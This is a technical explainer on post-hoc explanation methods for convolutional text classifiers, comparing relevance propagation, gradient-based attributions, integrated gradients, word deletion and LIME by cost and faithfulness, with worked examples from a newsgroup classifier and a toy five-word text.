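# Explaining convolutional text classifiers after training: what the methods cost and how far their explanations reach

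## How a convolutional text classifier decides, and what it means to explain it

A convolutional text classifier, or text CNN, is a small neural network that sorts texts into fixed categories, such as film reviews into positive and negative, questions by type, or product descriptions by customs code. It turns each word into a vector of numbers, slides short filters over the sequence of vectors, keeps each filter's highest score anywhere in the text, and computes the category from those maxima alone. The design dates from 2014 and can be written as four formulas, but someone who sees the output "positive" cannot tell which words produced it, because the numbers in between come from training and have no labels.

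Researchers have built many methods for tracing a classifier's output back to words. Some need a single backward pass through the network, some run it thousands of times with words removed, and some summarise what each filter responds to. The methods differ in how much computation they need and in whether they explain the output for one text or the whole model. Two methods can also produce different explanations for the same text.

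### The model, step by step

The standard convolutional text classifier comes from Kim's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014) and is a slight variant of a network that Ronan Collobert and colleagues published in 2011. The notation here follows *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018).

**Word vectors.** The classifier represents each of the n words in the text as a word embedding, a vector w of d numbers. Kim used vectors of 300 numbers that earlier researchers had trained on 100 billion words of Google News. Words used in similar ways have vectors that lie close together. Training the classifier can keep these vectors fixed or adjust them to the task.

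**Windows.** A filter of width ℓ works on n-grams of ℓ consecutive words. The network stacks their vectors into one long vector,

u_i = [w_i; …; w_(i+ℓ−1)],

and does so for every starting position i. Where a text is too short, padding tokens (filler symbols with a vector of their own) make up the length.

**Filter scores.** Filter number j is a vector f_j of ℓ·d learned weights. Its score for the n-gram at position i is the dot product

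F_ij = u_i · f_j,

that is, the sum of the products of matching entries. Image filters move over a picture in two directions. Text filters, as *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025) explains, are as wide as the embedding, so they move only along the sentence and always take in whole words. Kim also adds a constant, the bias, to every score of a filter. Jacovi and colleagues leave it out of their analysis because it is the same for all n-grams and cannot change which of them scores highest.

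**Max-pooling.** From all the scores of a filter the network keeps one:

p_j = ReLU(max over i of F_ij).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Kim applies it before taking the maximum, which gives the same result. The n-gram with the highest score for a filter is that filter's winning n-gram. Taking the maximum discards the filter's scores for all other n-grams, even those close to the highest.

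**Output.** The last layer is a table of weights W with one row per category and one column per filter. Multiplying it by the pooled values gives each category a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum:

o = softmax(Wp).

The pooling step discards most of the filter scores. Kim used filters three, four and five words wide, with 100 of each. A film-review sentence in his data averages 20 words, which gives 18, 17 and 16 windows, or 51 in all, and therefore 5,100 filter scores. Pooling keeps 300 of these, and the last layer receives no information about which words they came from or where those words stood in the sentence. Kim's classifier still beat the best published results at the time on four of seven benchmarks.

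### Where text CNNs still run

Transformers, networks in which the representation of each word depends on the other words of the text, have since taken over most of this work. The current debate is about which kind to use. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) recommends fine-tuned encoders as the default for fixed categories, since they cost one to two orders of magnitude less to run than prompted large language models. Zhang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification*, compared the two on six datasets and found that the encoders, though smaller, often did better.

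Text CNNs are still used where texts are short and running costs matter. In *Operationalization of Machine Learning with Serverless Architecture*, Kandappareddigari, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) at the electrical-equipment company Schneider Electric use one to assign customs codes to product descriptions, the shorter of which average 15 characters. It reached 98 per cent accuracy on test data. A recurrent network (one that reads the words in sequence) reached 97 per cent once the team had rebalanced the training data. The team argues that transformers might do as well at a higher long-term cost, but it did not include one in its comparison, so this claim rests on the company's judgement. The team also names explainability as a priority, which a CNN does not provide by itself.

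Text CNNs are also used as parts of larger systems. In *Minerva*, Alam, Piplai and colleagues (2026) train language models to classify security threats and have them write short justifications for answers they were shown. A text CNN scores those justifications as one of the checks on what goes back into training.

### What counts as an explanation

All the methods discussed here are post-hoc, meaning they explain a model that is already trained, without changing it. Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, contrast this with ante-hoc explanation, where the explanation comes from the predicting model itself, as with the weights of a linear regression. They describe post-hoc methods as using a second model to produce the explanation, but this isn't true of all of them. Relevance propagation, which their survey also classes as post-hoc, works backwards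 through the classifier's own weights, without a second model.

A local explanation concerns the model's output on one text. A global explanation describes the trained model "independently of any specific prediction", as *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) puts it. Jacovi and colleagues make the same distinction, calling the two prediction interpretability and model interpretability. Cesarini and colleagues add a middle category, the cohort, for explanations that cover a subgroup of the data.

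For text, a local explanation usually consists of word scores, which measure how much each word contributed to one output of the model. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni applied relevance propagation starting from the category score before softmax, whereas LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), explains the probability after softmax. The choice of output matters because softmax flattens differences when the probability is near zero or one, so a word can change the score a lot and the probability hardly at all.

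Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes, regardless of whether people find the explanation convincing. Suppose a review classifier has learned that a certain studio's name tends to appear with praise. A faithful explanation gives the name a high score, even though most readers will think it a poor reason. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni use this distinction to criticize tests that compare word scores with words chosen by human experts, because a mismatch may come from a bad explanation method, an inaccurate model, or a model that "reasons" differently from people.

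A printout of a text CNN would, in a sense, be a completely faithful explanation of it, but it would be too long to read, since Kim's filters alone hold 360,000 weights. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an explanation short enough to read usually can't be completely faithful to the model, and instead require it to match the model's behaviour near the text being explained. Every method has to make some compromise of this sort, and the interesting differences between methods are in what they give up.

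### Three meanings of "local"

The word "local" causes confusion, because the literature also uses it for two things that have nothing to do with the number of texts.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call a method local if it describes how the output responds to infinitesimal changes in the input, and global if it describes the effect of a feature compared with a baseline, such as its absence. Their example is a forecast of capital from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The local attributions are the slopes, 1.05 and 10, which make the second investment far more important. If someone puts 1,000 dollars into the first and 10 into the second, the global attributions, compared with investing nothing, are 1,050 dollars for the first and 100 for the second. Both sets of attributions are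 correct, and even the global ones explain the forecast for only a single portfolio.

So a method can be "global" in Ancona and colleagues' sense and still explain only one text. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, also treats the size of the change as a separate axis. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) uses the terms the same way. It calls the raw gradient local and the gradient multiplied by the input global, and advises against comparing the two kinds because they measure different things. LIME is hard to place on this axis because its "vicinity" consists of versions of the text with whole words missing, sometimes most of them, and the method only gives more weight to the versions that stay close to the original.

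An explanation can also be local within the sentence. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) approximates the Shapley value, a word's average marginal contribution over all orders in which the words could be added, by looking only at the word's neighbours. To score "not" in a sentence about a heartwarming film, C-Shapley can compare "not heartwarming" with "heartwarming". It skips combinations such as "It not heartwarming", which hardly occur in real text and on which the model's behaviour may mean little. Adding or removing whole words changes the input a lot, but all the changes are within a few positions of the word being scored. Scoring all d words of a text with neighbourhoods of size k takes a number of model runs that grows as k²d, while the number for the exact calculation grows exponentially with d.

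Below, "local" on its own always means "about one text".

### Vectors are not words

Readers want a score for each word, but the classifier's input represents each word as a vector. A method that works through the network's arithmetic, such as taking the gradient, returns one number for every entry of every vector. Each vector in Kim's model has 300 entries, so a five-word text gets 1,500 numbers. The 300 dimensions have no names, and Ribeiro and colleagues use embeddings as their example of features that people cannot understand.

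The usual remedy is to add up the numbers that belong to each word. For a single filter this is exact, because the dot product is itself a sum of the contributions from each word in the n-gram. Jacovi and colleagues use these contributions to see which word was most responsible for the score of the highest-scoring n-gram. But if one dimension contributes +5 and another −5, the word gets a zero, just like a word the filter ignores. Taking absolute values first would avoid this cancellation, but it would also remove the distinction between evidence for a category and evidence against it. Ancona and colleagues raise this objection to saliency maps, which use absolute values.

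Small changes are also harder to interpret for text than for images, because a slightly altered pixel is still a pixel, while a slightly altered vector for "great" generally matches no word. Moving to the nearest real word may reverse the meaning. In the vectors that Kim started from, the closest neighbour of "bad" was "good". It became "terrible" after the vectors were adjusted by training on film reviews.

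Methods that delete words avoid infinitesimal changes and run into another question, namely what a deleted word leaves behind. Whatever takes its place is the reference input. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on attribution methods, finds no consensus on which reference is best, and for a text CNN there are at least three candidates:

- A zero vector. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni use an all-zero input for one of their methods. It has the convenient property that its dot product with any filter is zero. But it is not a word, and unless the padding happens to be zero, the network never met it in training.
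- The padding token. The network knows this one, which can be a drawback. In one product review that Jacovi and colleagues take apart, the winning n-gram of a "positive" filter is two padding tokens followed by "my". The second padding token adds 1.65 to the score and "my" adds 0.16. Putting padding in place of a word can therefore create evidence.
- Nothing, with the gap closed. This produces n-grams that the text did not contain. Strike "not" from "did not work" and the filters receive "did work".

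The same model and text can yield different word scores depending on the reference used, so a word score means little unless one knows its reference. LIME describes a text as a list of words present or absent, which is easy to understand, but the classifier still needs an input to run on when a word is absent, so one must still choose how to represent that absence.

### Cost per text and one-off cost

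A convenient way to measure the computation a method needs is to count model evaluations, each of which is one run of the classifier on one input. Ancona and colleagues group methods by how many evaluations they need. Backpropagation-based methods score every word with one or a few forward and backward passes, however long the text is. Methods that alter the input need a new run for every alteration. Deleting each word of a 20-word sentence in turn takes 21 evaluations, including the run on the intact sentence. LIME takes 5,000 as Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni ran it.

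These computations must be repeated in full for each text, since nothing carries over from one explanation to the next. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the computation for a LIME explanation depends only on the number of samples and the time the model takes for each, not on the size of the dataset.

Other methods require a one-off computation before they can explain any text. Jacovi and colleagues first run the classifier over a whole collection of texts to find the score above which a filter's winning n-gram is informative about the category. After that, explaining each text takes a single evaluation. The initial computation is often modest for a text CNN. Running the model once on each of the 10,662 sentences in Kim's film-review data takes about as much computation as explaining about 500 sentences by word-by-word deletion, or producing two LIME explanations with 5,000 samples each.

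The comparison changes if the model is retrained often. Schneider Electric's system retrains automatically when the incoming data drift, and each retraining produces new filters, so someone has to repeat the one-off work.

### A five-word example

A toy classifier lets us compare the methods' results by hand. The text is "great plot and excellent cast". The classifier's only filter has width one and scores "excellent" 3, "great" 2 and every other word 0. A deleted word also scores 0, as a zero vector would in a filter without bias. The classifier outputs the maximum score and labels a text positive if that score is at least 1.5. In the notation above, the filter scores are (2, 0, 0, 3, 0), the pooled value p is 3, and the cut-off at 1.5 replaces the softmax layer.

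Only two words can make a difference, so four cases describe the model's behaviour on this text and all its shortened versions:

| Of "great" and "excellent", the text keeps | Output | Category |
|---|---|---|
| both | 3 | positive |
| only "excellent" | 3 | positive |
| only "great" | 2 | positive |
| neither | 0 | negative |

We can see the whole model and know exactly how it behaves, but it is still unclear how much each word contributed to the 3. Max pooling kept the score of "excellent" and discarded the score of "great", which is a reason to give "great" no credit. Yet "great" would have made the text positive on its own, and a reader would not learn this from an explanation that leaves it out.

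## Tracing the decision backwards: relevance propagation on a newsgroup classifier

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the score a network gives to one category and divides it among the inputs, working back from the output one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it for images in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They defined LRP as any way of dividing the classifier's output in which the relevance scores of every layer add up to that output. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) were the first to apply it to text, in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, using a text CNN similar to Kim's.

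### The classifier

Arras and colleagues trained a network to sort posts from 20 internet discussion groups, such as sci.space, sci.med and rec.motorcycles, by the group they came from. They used the 20 Newsgroups dataset, which has 11,314 posts for training and 7,532 for testing. They removed headers, punctuation and numbers and cut every post after 400 words. Each word enters the network as a word2vec vector of 300 numbers, from the same Google News collection that Kim used, and these vectors stayed fixed during training. The network has 800 filters, each two words wide, followed by ReLU, max-pooling over the whole post and one output layer.

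This classifier got 80.19 per cent of the test posts right. The best published result the team knew of was 83.0 per cent, but they aimed to explain a reasonable classifier rather than beat the record. A post of 400 words has 399 windows, so the filters produce 319,200 scores, and pooling keeps 800 of them.

### The propagation rule

The user first picks the category to explain, which need not be the one the classifier chose. That category's score before softmax becomes its starting relevance, and all other categories start at zero.

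Each unit j then hands its relevance R_j down to its n inputs. If input i has the value x_i and the weight w_ij, and the unit has the bias b_j, the rule is

z_ij = x_i · w_ij + b_j/n

R_(i←j) = (z_ij + s_j/n) / (Σ_i z_ij + s_j) · R_j.

The number z_ij is what input i contributed to unit j in the forward pass, plus an equal share of the bias. The small term s_j is +0.01 or −0.01, matching the sign of the sum, and keeps the denominator away from zero. If an input feeds several units, its relevance is the sum of what it receives from each. The fractions for each unit sum to 1, so the relevances in every layer add up to the category score. Arras and colleagues call this the conservation property.

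Suppose a filter's winning n-gram gets 4 from its first word, −1 from its second and 1 from the bias, for a total of 4, and the filter's relevance is 8. Ignoring the small term and splitting the bias equally between the words, the two values of z are 4.5 and −0.5. The first word receives 4.5/4 · 8 = 9 and the second receives −1. The negative score means the second word counts against the category.

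Max-pooling has no weights, so relevance propagation needs a separate rule for it. This winner-take-all rule assigns all the relevance of a pooled value to the n-gram that gave the filter its highest activation. Gradients pass through a max-pooling layer the same way during training.

At the input, each word has 300 relevances, one per entry of its vector. Adding them gives the word score.

### Why one backward pass is enough

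Before softmax, a text CNN has only two steps that are not linear, the choice of the maximum and ReLU. Suppose we hold fixed which n-gram wins for each filter and which pooled values are positive. Both steps then drop out and the score becomes a plain sum. Let i(j) be the position where filter j's winning n-gram starts, f_j^m the part of the filter that meets the n-gram's word number m (counting from 0), and A the set of filters with a positive pooled value. The score of category k is

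score_k = Σ_(j in A) W_kj · (Σ_m w_(i(j)+m) · f_j^m + b_j) + c_k,

where c_k is the bias of the output layer. Apart from the biases, every term contains the vector of exactly one word. Collecting the terms for word t gives its contribution

C_t = Σ_j W_kj · (w_t · f_j^(t−i(j))),

where the sum runs over the filters in A whose winning n-gram includes word t. The contributions of all words, together with the bias terms, add up to the score exactly. There is no sampling and no approximation.

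This is why the explanation takes little computation. The forward pass already computed all these products when it scored the n-grams, so a program only has to store the positions of the winning n-grams. Even if it recomputes the products, the 800 winning n-grams need 800 × 600 = 480,000 multiplications, which is 1/399 of the about 191.5 million needed to score all windows of a 400-word post. Software that applies the general rule through every layer does more work than this, but still needs only one forward and one backward pass. Explaining a second category for the same post takes one more backward pass.

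The method called gradient times input gives exactly the contributions derived above, and any deep-learning library can compute it. With the winners fixed, the gradient of the score with respect to w_t is the sum of the filter parts that are applied to word t, each multiplied by its output weight. The dot product of this gradient with w_t is C_t.

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) proved in *Not Just a Black Box* that LRP reduces to gradient times input in piecewise linear networks if the denominator includes the bias. The denominator at each unit is then the unit's own activation, which cancels against the relevance arriving from the layer above, leaving only inputs and weights. Ancona and colleagues proved the same for networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU. The rule in the newsgroup study differs from gradient times input only through the small term and the shares of the bias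 it gives to the words.

The 2024 technical review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* describes deep networks as piecewise-linear models whose weights and biases depend on which units are active. In a text CNN with a single layer of filters, the activation pattern is the list of winning n-grams and filters with positive pooled values. All inputs that share this list form one linear region, within which the contributions C_t are exact.

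### Bias terms and integrated gradients

A unit's bias doesn't come from any word, so a method needs a convention for distributing it. Arras and colleagues divide it equally among the unit's inputs. At the output layer, all 800 filters therefore get a share of the category's bias, even those whose pooled value is 0, so some relevance can end up on words that contributed nothing to the score.

In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove that the output of a ReLU network without biases is exactly the sum of gradient times input, and that a network with biases needs an additional term for each bias.

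A second way of dealing with biases is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed for a related problem. A gradient can be zero although the input mattered. Their example is the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives x no credit for the rise. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x:

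IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

The results add up to the difference between the outputs at x and x′. A computer approximates the integral in steps, each of which requires a gradient computation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5 per cent, and they advise checking the sum against the difference in outputs and adding steps if the two are too far apart. For text they use zero vectors as the reference, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word.

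One of their test cases was a text CNN of Kim's design that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. The attributions identified "how many" and "total number" as signs of a numeric answer. They also showed that "charles" had become a trigger for the yes/no category, a fault the model's users would want to know about.

The table shows four ways of treating the bias, using one filter with output weight 1 as the example. The first word of the filter's winning n-gram contributes 2 and the second contributes 1. The bias is −1, so the pooled value is 2.

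| Method | First word | Second word | Bias listed separately | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | no | 3 |
| Separate bias terms | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| LRP with the bias shared equally | 1.5 | 0.5 | no | 2 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1.33 | 0.67 | no | 2 |

The ratio between the two words ranges from 2 to 3, although all four methods describe the same three numbers. Software packages can also give different results for the same method. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) compares two packages on a network with one input of 1, one weight of 1 and a bias of −0.25, which gives an output of 0.75. With the same variant of LRP, innsight returns a relevance of 0.75 and innvestigate returns 1. The paper explains that innvestigate probably counts the negative bias among the positive contributions.

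Integrated gradients can take fewer than 20 passes on a text CNN. Each point on the path from the zero vectors to the text multiplies every word vector by the same number α, so every filter score, apart from its bias, is also multiplied by α. The bias does not change which n-gram scores highest for a filter, so the same n-gram scores highest along the whole path. Without biases, the gradient is constant along the path, and integrated gradients equal gradient times input.

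Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove this in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* for every network whose output scales in proportion to its input. They build such networks by removing the biases, and report that doing so reduced accuracy surprisingly little in the two application domains they tried.

If we keep the biases, the only thing that can change along the line is whether a filter's score is above zero. In the table's example, the score is 3α − 1, which is positive for the last two thirds of the line, so the words get two thirds of 2 and two thirds of 1. We can work this out for each filter from a single forward pass.

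The shortcut works only for the score before softmax. Sundararajan and colleagues define their method for outputs between 0 and 1, and the gradient of a probability changes along the line, so the steps are necessary. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the score before the final nonlinearity anyway. In their example, an input of 100 to a sigmoid function, which levels off at 1, contributes 0.5 when it is alone and 0.25 when a second input of 100 is added. Its contribution to the sum before the sigmoid is 100 in both cases.

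### Squared gradients and the word-deletion test

Arras and colleagues compared LRP with sensitivity analysis, an older method that scores each input by its squared partial derivative,

R_d = (∂f/∂x_d)².

A word's score is the sum of the squared partial derivatives of the category score over the 300 entries of the word's vector. Computing it also takes one backward pass, but it measures how steeply the category score would change if the word's vector moved a little. The word scores add up to the squared length of the gradient instead of the category score.

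In a text CNN, the gradient for a word consists only of filter weights and output weights. The word's own vector affects the gradient only by helping to determine which n-grams max-pooling selects. In a selected n-gram such as "the shuttle", "the" can get a high sensitivity because the filter has large weights in that position, even if "the" adds nothing to the filter's score.

Squaring also removes the sign. In one sci.space post from the study, LRP gives the word "ride" a strongly negative score for categories other than rec.motorcycles, while sensitivity analysis gives it a mildly positive one.

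The team compared the methods by deleting words and measuring how the classifier's accuracy changed. They used the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words and computed each post's word scores once, for its true category, before deleting any words. They deleted a word by setting its vector to zero.

In the first experiment, they deleted the highest-scoring words first from posts that the classifier had got right. Accuracy fell fastest when they ranked the words with LRP, more slowly with sensitivity analysis, and slowest when they deleted words at random. In the second experiment, they deleted the lowest-scoring words first from posts that the classifier had got wrong. With LRP, accuracy rose because the deleted words had counted against the true category. With sensitivity analysis, the deletions had less effect than random ones.

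The signs of LRP's scores clearly carry information about the model. But the second experiment is a weak comparison between the methods, because squared gradients are never negative. Their lowest scores are mostly zeros, which belong to words without influence, so the result was almost certain in advance.

Replacing words with zero vectors also suits LRP. Its scores are close to gradient times input, which measures a word's contribution relative to a zero vector, the same replacement the test uses. Using padding tokens or closing the gap left by the word might have produced different curves. Sundararajan and colleagues distrust tests of this kind altogether, since the network's score can fall simply because the training data contained no such inputs.

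LRP is nearly equal to gradient times input, so the test in effect compares two ways of using the same gradient. LRP's advantage comes from multiplying the gradient by the word vector and keeping the sign. Later comparisons cover how LRP fares against methods that run the model many times.

### A linear classifier for comparison

The same team extended the study in *What is relevant in a text document?* (2017). They trained two more text CNNs, with filters one and three words wide, and a linear support vector machine (SVM) with one weight per category for each of 70,631 vocabulary words. The SVM multiplies each weight by a value that is high for words frequent in the post but rare elsewhere, and adds up the results. Each word's LRP score is its product plus an equal share of the bias. Because a linear classifier has only one linear region, the products are exact for every post.

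The deletion results held for all three CNNs, with up to 50 words deleted per post. In a third experiment, the team took misclassified posts and deleted the words most relevant to the wrongly chosen category. Accuracy again rose most with LRP. In the first experiment, accuracy fell faster for filters two and three words wide than for single-word filters. The team suggests that deleting a word also obscures the meaning of its neighbours, which fits how the wider filters work, since each word belongs to two or three of their windows.

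LRP and sensitivity analysis agree less than their common gradient might suggest. The team compared the words each method ranked highest for the CNN with filters two words wide, using 1,165 posts from three categories. The top word was the same in 81.9 per cent of the posts, the top two in 42.6 per cent and the top four in only 4.0 per cent.

The SVM matched the CNNs in accuracy, with 80.10 per cent against 79.75 to 80.19, but its word scores were very different. In one sci.space post, the SVM gave large scores for sci.med to "the", "is" and "of", and counted "sickness" and "distress" against that category. Across the test set, the name "henry" was among its strongest words for sci.space, because 79.1 per cent of its 201 training occurrences were in that group. The CNN's top words were about the topic. In the same sci.space post, it also gave relevance to "weightlessness", which never occurred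 in the training posts but has a word2vec vector that the filters can score.

The authors conclude that the CNN is easier to explain. But the SVM's scores are faithful, because that classifier does rely on "henry", and a method that hid this would be worse. The difference is in the quality of the evidence the two models use, which is useful to know because their accuracy is the same.

To measure the difference, the team turned each post into a single vector by adding up its word vectors, weighted by their relevance. A finer version weights each of the 300 entries in a word vector by its own relevance before adding. For the SVM, the vector is the list of word relevances. The team then classified half of the posts by their nearest neighbours among the other half and averaged the accuracy over ten random splits. They call the best average over different numbers of neighbours the explanatory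 power index.

| Weighting of the words | Index |
|---|---|
| CNN with filters two words wide, LRP per vector entry | 0.8076 |
| Same CNN, sensitivity analysis per vector entry | 0.7993 |
| SVM, LRP | 0.7978 |
| Same CNN, LRP per word | 0.7847 |
| Same CNN, sensitivity analysis per word | 0.7767 |
| word2vec vectors weighted by word frequency statistics | 0.6816 |
| word2vec vectors, all words equal | 0.6208 |

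The CNN's lead over the SVM is significant only at the 0.10 level, and it depends on using the relevance of single vector entries, which people can't interpret. With word-level relevance scores, which are what a reader sees, the CNN does worse than the SVM.

Another problem with the index is that the relevances explain the category the classifier predicted, so the document vectors can encode that prediction. A neighbour search that recovered the prediction would score about as well as the classifier, and the best index does come close to the CNN's accuracy of 80.19 per cent. The weightings at the bottom of the table involve no classifier, so the large gap between them and the best index is weak evidence that LRP picks out the right words.

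### Word lists for each category

The team also used LRP to describe a whole category. They computed the relevance of every word in every test post for one chosen category, whatever group the post came from, and listed the words with the highest scores. In the 2016 preprint of the extended study, the list for sci.space begins with "spacecraft" (11.0), "orbit" (10.8) and "NASA" (8.6), and the list for sci.med begins with "symptoms" (7.3) and "treatments" (6.6).

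This takes one forward and one backward pass for each of the 7,532 posts, which is little more computation than testing the classifier. The resulting list goes partway towards a global explanation, but a word can enter it through a high score in a single post. The list also doesn't show which filters respond to a word or how often the word decides a post's classification. The authors could not distinguish the quality of LRP's lists from that of lists produced by sensitivity analysis, although the two methods differed within single posts.

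*Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words* (Horn, Arras and colleagues, 2017) instead adds up each word's relevance over all posts in a category, so that rare but decisive words do not dominate. It shows the results as word clouds, which the FIND experiments later use for single features of a CNN. Horn and colleagues used a linear SVM because they wanted results within minutes, and a CNN typically takes hours to train.

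### When another n-gram takes over

The extended study counts the CNN's tendency to highlight few words in its explanations as an advantage, and attributes it to max-pooling. However, such explanations can leave out words that the filter responds to. In the five-word example "great plot and excellent cast", the filter scores "excellent" 3 and "great" 2, and there are no biases. LRP, gradient times input and integrated gradients from zero all give "excellent" 3 and every other word, including "great", 0.

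These scores add up to the output, as they should. But deleting "excellent" lowers the output only from 3 to 2, because "great" then has the highest score, and the text stays positive. The score of 3 correctly describes the effect of small changes. If the filter's score for "excellent" fell from 3 to 2.5, the output would also fall by 0.5. This holds until the filter's score for "excellent" reaches 2. Below that, the input is in another linear region, where the output depends only on "great".

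The same reasoning gives a bound for any filter. Let s be the winning n-gram's score, c the positive amount that word t contributes to it, and r the score of the best n-gram that does not contain t. Setting t's vector to zero lowers the winning n-gram's score to s − c and leaves the other's at r. The filter's maximum therefore falls by at most the smaller of c and s − r. In the example, c is 3 and s − r is 1.

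Long posts repeat phrases, so s − r will often be small. If the two-word phrase that gives a filter its maximum occurs twice, s − r is zero. Deleting one copy then leaves the maximum unchanged, but LRP still gives all of the filter's relevance to one copy. Because some of the 800 filters count against the category, these errors can make a word's total too high or too low.

This also affects the deletion test. The team ranked the words once, on the intact post, but after some deletions other n-grams become winners, and their words may be low in that ranking. Recomputing the scores after every deletion would keep the ranking up to date but would require another forward and backward pass each time.

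Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients correctly predict the effect of deleting any set of words only if the model behaves linearly. A shallow network without convolution that they trained on film reviews came close to linear behaviour, with each word contributing almost independently of the rest. A text CNN comes close only as long as deletions don't change which positions max-pooling selects.

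It is debatable whether "great" should get any credit when "excellent" is also present. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, the minimum of two inputs with the values 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to the smaller input, since it alone determines the result, while the Shapley value gives each input half. The researchers consider the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective. The drop when "excellent" is removed is a matter of fact, however, and the most direct way to measure it is to run the classifier again without the word.

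## Deleting words and fitting a simple model: LIME on text

Leave-one-out deletion scores a word by running the classifier again without it. If f(x) is the output for a text x, the score of word t is

D_t = f(x) − f(x without t).

A positive score means that deleting the word lowers the output, so the word supports the category. Scoring all n words takes n + 1 model evaluations. The procedure uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works for any model that accepts a text and returns a number.

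In the five-word example, deleting "excellent" lowers the output from 3 to 2, so the word scores 1, while "great" again scores 0. Both scores correctly measure the effect of deleting the word, but they add up to 1 instead of the output of 3. Deleting one word at a time also can't find evidence that occurs twice. If the text were "excellent plot and excellent cast", deleting either "excellent" would change nothing, and every word would score 0.

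### Reusing the filter scores

With a text CNN, a program can compute the leave-one-out scores with much less work than n + 1 full runs, because replacing a word with a zero vector changes only the windows that contain it, at most ℓ of them for a filter of width ℓ. In Kim's network, which has 100 filters each of widths three, four and five, deleting one word from a 20-word sentence changes at most 1,200 of the 5,100 filter scores. In the newsgroup classifier, deleting one word from a 400-word post changes at most two of each filter's 399 scores.

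The saving grows with the length of the text. Each window contains ℓ words, so the program rescores it ℓ times over all n deletions. For the 400-word post and filters two words wide, this amounts to about three passes through the filters (one for the intact text and two for the deletions) instead of 401.

Even the rescoring needs no new multiplications. A zero vector only removes the word's own product from a filter score, and the forward pass has already computed that product:

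new score = F_ij − w_t · f_j^(t−i),

where f_j^(t−i) is the part of filter j that meets word t. The filter's new maximum is the larger of two numbers, the best of the reduced scores and the best score among the windows without word t. A program can find the second number for every t by keeping running maxima from both ends of the text. After that, only the small output layer has to run again for each deletion.

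With the padding token as the reference input, the same windows change, but the padding's product replaces the word's. If the gap is closed instead, up to ℓ windows disappear and up to ℓ − 1 new ones appear across it. In all three cases the program needs access to the filters, which a method designed for any classifier does not require.

### LIME step by step

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) deletes many words at once, in thousands of random combinations, and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model is a surrogate, and its coefficients serve as word scores. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out the procedure as the standard software runs it:

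1. LIME lists the d distinct words of the text. A vector z of d zeros and ones records which of them a shortened version still contains. A word that occurs ten times has one entry, and LIME removes all ten occurrences together.
2. It draws a number s between 1 and d, all equally likely, and deletes s randomly chosen words. It repeats this 5,000 times by default.
3. It runs the classifier on every shortened text and records the probability of the category.
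4. It gives each shortened text the weight π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν²), where ν is the bandwidth, 0.25 by default.
5. It chooses the coefficients β that minimise Σ π_i · (f(x_i) − β_0 − Σ_j β_j z_ij)², the weighted squared error of the linear model. The software also adds a small penalty on large coefficients, which hardly matters with 5,000 samples.

Ribeiro and colleagues keep the explanation short by first selecting K words with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then fitting the simple model to only those words. KernelSHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values, keeps LIME's design but changes the weights on the perturbed samples.

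LIME's neighbourhood of the original text is wide. The average sample lacks about half its words. With the default bandwidth, a sample missing one of 20 words has a weight of 0.99, one missing half its words has a weight of 0.50, and one missing three quarters has a weight of 0.14.

The 5,000 runs take most of the computing time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees, and about 10 minutes for a large image network. For a text with 20 distinct words, about a fifth of the runs repeat an earlier one, so storing the outputs would make them unnecessary. LIME deletes a single word in about 250 of the 5,000 samples, although this can produce only 20 different texts, and it deletes every word in about 250 more.

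The stored products save far more for a text CNN. With Kim's filters and a 20-word sentence, a program can multiply every word's vector by every part of every filter in advance. This produces 24,000 numbers and takes 1.2 times as many multiplications as a normal pass. The filter scores of any shortened text are sums of these numbers, even if the remaining words close up and form new n-grams. Each run then needs about 1/300 of the usual arithmetic, and all 5,000 runs together take less arithmetic than 20 normal passes. LIME's software can't do this because it treats the classifier as a black box.

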